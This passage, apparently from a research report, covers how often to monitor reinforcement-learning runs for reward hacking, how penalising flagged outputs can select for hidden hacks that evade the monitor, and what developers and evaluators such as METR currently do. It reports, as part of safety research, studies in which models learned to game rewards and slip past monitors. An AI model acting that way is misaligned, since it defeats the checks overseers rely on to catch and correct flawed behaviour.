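A takeover that lasts 30 generations has a 70% chance of falling wholly between checks made every 100. Checks every 30 guarantee one look at it, and checks every 10 guarantee three. A look near the end is of little use, so the schedule also has to leave time to act:

$$\text{time between checks} + \text{time to evaluate} + \text{time to respond} \le \text{lead time}.$$

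Beigi and colleagues measured a precursor score that gave about 40 steps of notice. If an evaluation takes as much time as 10 training steps and a decision takes another 10, checks can be at most 20 steps apart.

Stopping a run can be quick. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When the warning sign is less clear-cut, checking the behaviour and deciding how to respond will probably take most of the lead time.

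A forecast could show when to check more often, but runs that start hacking early are hard to predict. SimHack's advantage over five real runs nearly vanished when Deng and colleagues used it to predict the date by which a fifth of runs would be mostly hacking, with an error score of 0.079 compared with 0.083 for the real runs. A schedule that suits one kind of exploit could also miss another. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, exploits based on tone or particular words tended to emerge early and self-praise later.

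Developers could reduce the work of monitoring by counting suspicious outputs at every step and running full evaluations only when the count rises. They can't rely on a single thorough evaluation at the start, because test results go out of date as the system changes. Sheth and colleagues make this point about open-ended systems, and argue that such a system can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once, partly because its products take more work to evaluate as they become more complex.

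### When a monitor becomes part of the reward

Watching a model doesn't change which behaviour gets reinforced, but penalising what a monitor flags does. Suppose a model uses two hacks that earn the same reward. The monitor catches a share $d_v$ of the visible hack and a smaller share $d_h$ of the hidden one, and each catch costs the model a penalty $c$. If $v$ and $h$ are the shares of outputs with each hack, the replicator equation gives

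$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{v} = c\,(d_v-d_h).$$

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of visible hacks and 20% of hidden ones, and 99% of hacks are visible at first. Tested before training, it catches 94% of hacks. If each caught hack is penalized by 2, half of the remaining hacks are hidden after about 3 time units, and the monitor catches 58%. That share keeps falling towards 20%. If hacks originally earned 1 more than honest work, hidden hacks still earn 0.6 more on average after penalties, so they can keep spreading while the number of alarms falls.

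The ratio stays the same if there is no penalty or if the monitor misses both hacks equally often. Wong and colleagues found evidence that the pattern of a monitor's mistakes matters. Penalties based on realistic monitors failed to prevent hacking in most of their programming runs. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked as well or better, even when they were less accurate before training. The model could learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones.

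A larger penalty makes hacking less rewarding but also speeds up the shift towards hidden hacks. Wong and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. Stronger interventions suppressed hacking better, but the model more often learned to evade the monitor.

Monitors that use internal measures can also fail when a model is trained against them. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared two ways of doing this. After the researchers used the monitors to adjust the reward, hacking stayed low and the monitors still flagged nearly all the hacks in a fixed set of examples. After they put the penalty directly into the training loss, the monitors flagged none of the same examples. The text was the same, so the monitors stopped flagging it because the model's internal activations had changed.

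Wong and colleagues found that ordinary reward penalties can also shift a model's activations away from what a monitor detects, so adjusting the reward is not always safe. A fixed set of examples can't show whether a model has switched to new hacks that the monitor misses.

One objection to keeping monitors out of training is that developers have to correct the problems they find. If they leave a known hack alone, the flawed reward will keep making it more common. Wong and colleagues also show that training against a monitor can work. They applied what they had learned to medical advice and biography writing, and some of the improved interventions brought hacking back to its level before training.

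Repairing the reward is safer where possible, because it removes the hack's advantage whether or not a monitor would catch it. Ofria's lineage tracking in Avida worked for a similar reason. But Deng and colleagues cite reports that loopholes have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or fix them. A developer who has to penalise flagged outputs can at least keep a second, different monitor out of training and compare the two. If the first stops flagging outputs while the second continues to, the model has probably learned to evade the first.

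If developers discard flagged runs until one passes the monitor, they are selecting for runs that pass it, even if the monitor never affects the reward. Suppose 30% of runs go wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 5% of the good ones. About 8% of the runs that pass are still bad. That is much better than 30%, and choosing among a few runs is far weaker selection than thousands of training updates. But the monitor missed all the bad runs that remain, so finding them requires a different test.

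Selection can also act by accident on the signals a monitor relies on. Google did this to a model's written reasoning when it misapplied a penalty, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the exposure of reasoning to grading among the problems at Anthropic. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had described readable reasoning as useful but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

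### What developers and evaluators do now

Developers already inspect training on a large scale. *Reward Hacking* reports that Anthropic used summarising tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. If the tools reviewed 300,000 randomly chosen transcripts and missed nothing, they had a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a behaviour that occurred once in 100,000 transcripts. A behaviour that rare would occur about 4,800 times in 481 million transcripts.

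In 2026 developers also began to interrupt training for safety reasons. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning after a series of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier to monitor them and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed closed until people could review them or an updated classifier was ready.

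OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI acknowledges that matching aviation's rigour is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

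The October review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how far current evidence falls short of that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than strong safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

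A capability jump could quickly undermine an assessment that depends on a model's capabilities being limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on a separate assessment with much greater access to private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR published this judgement nearly four months after that date.
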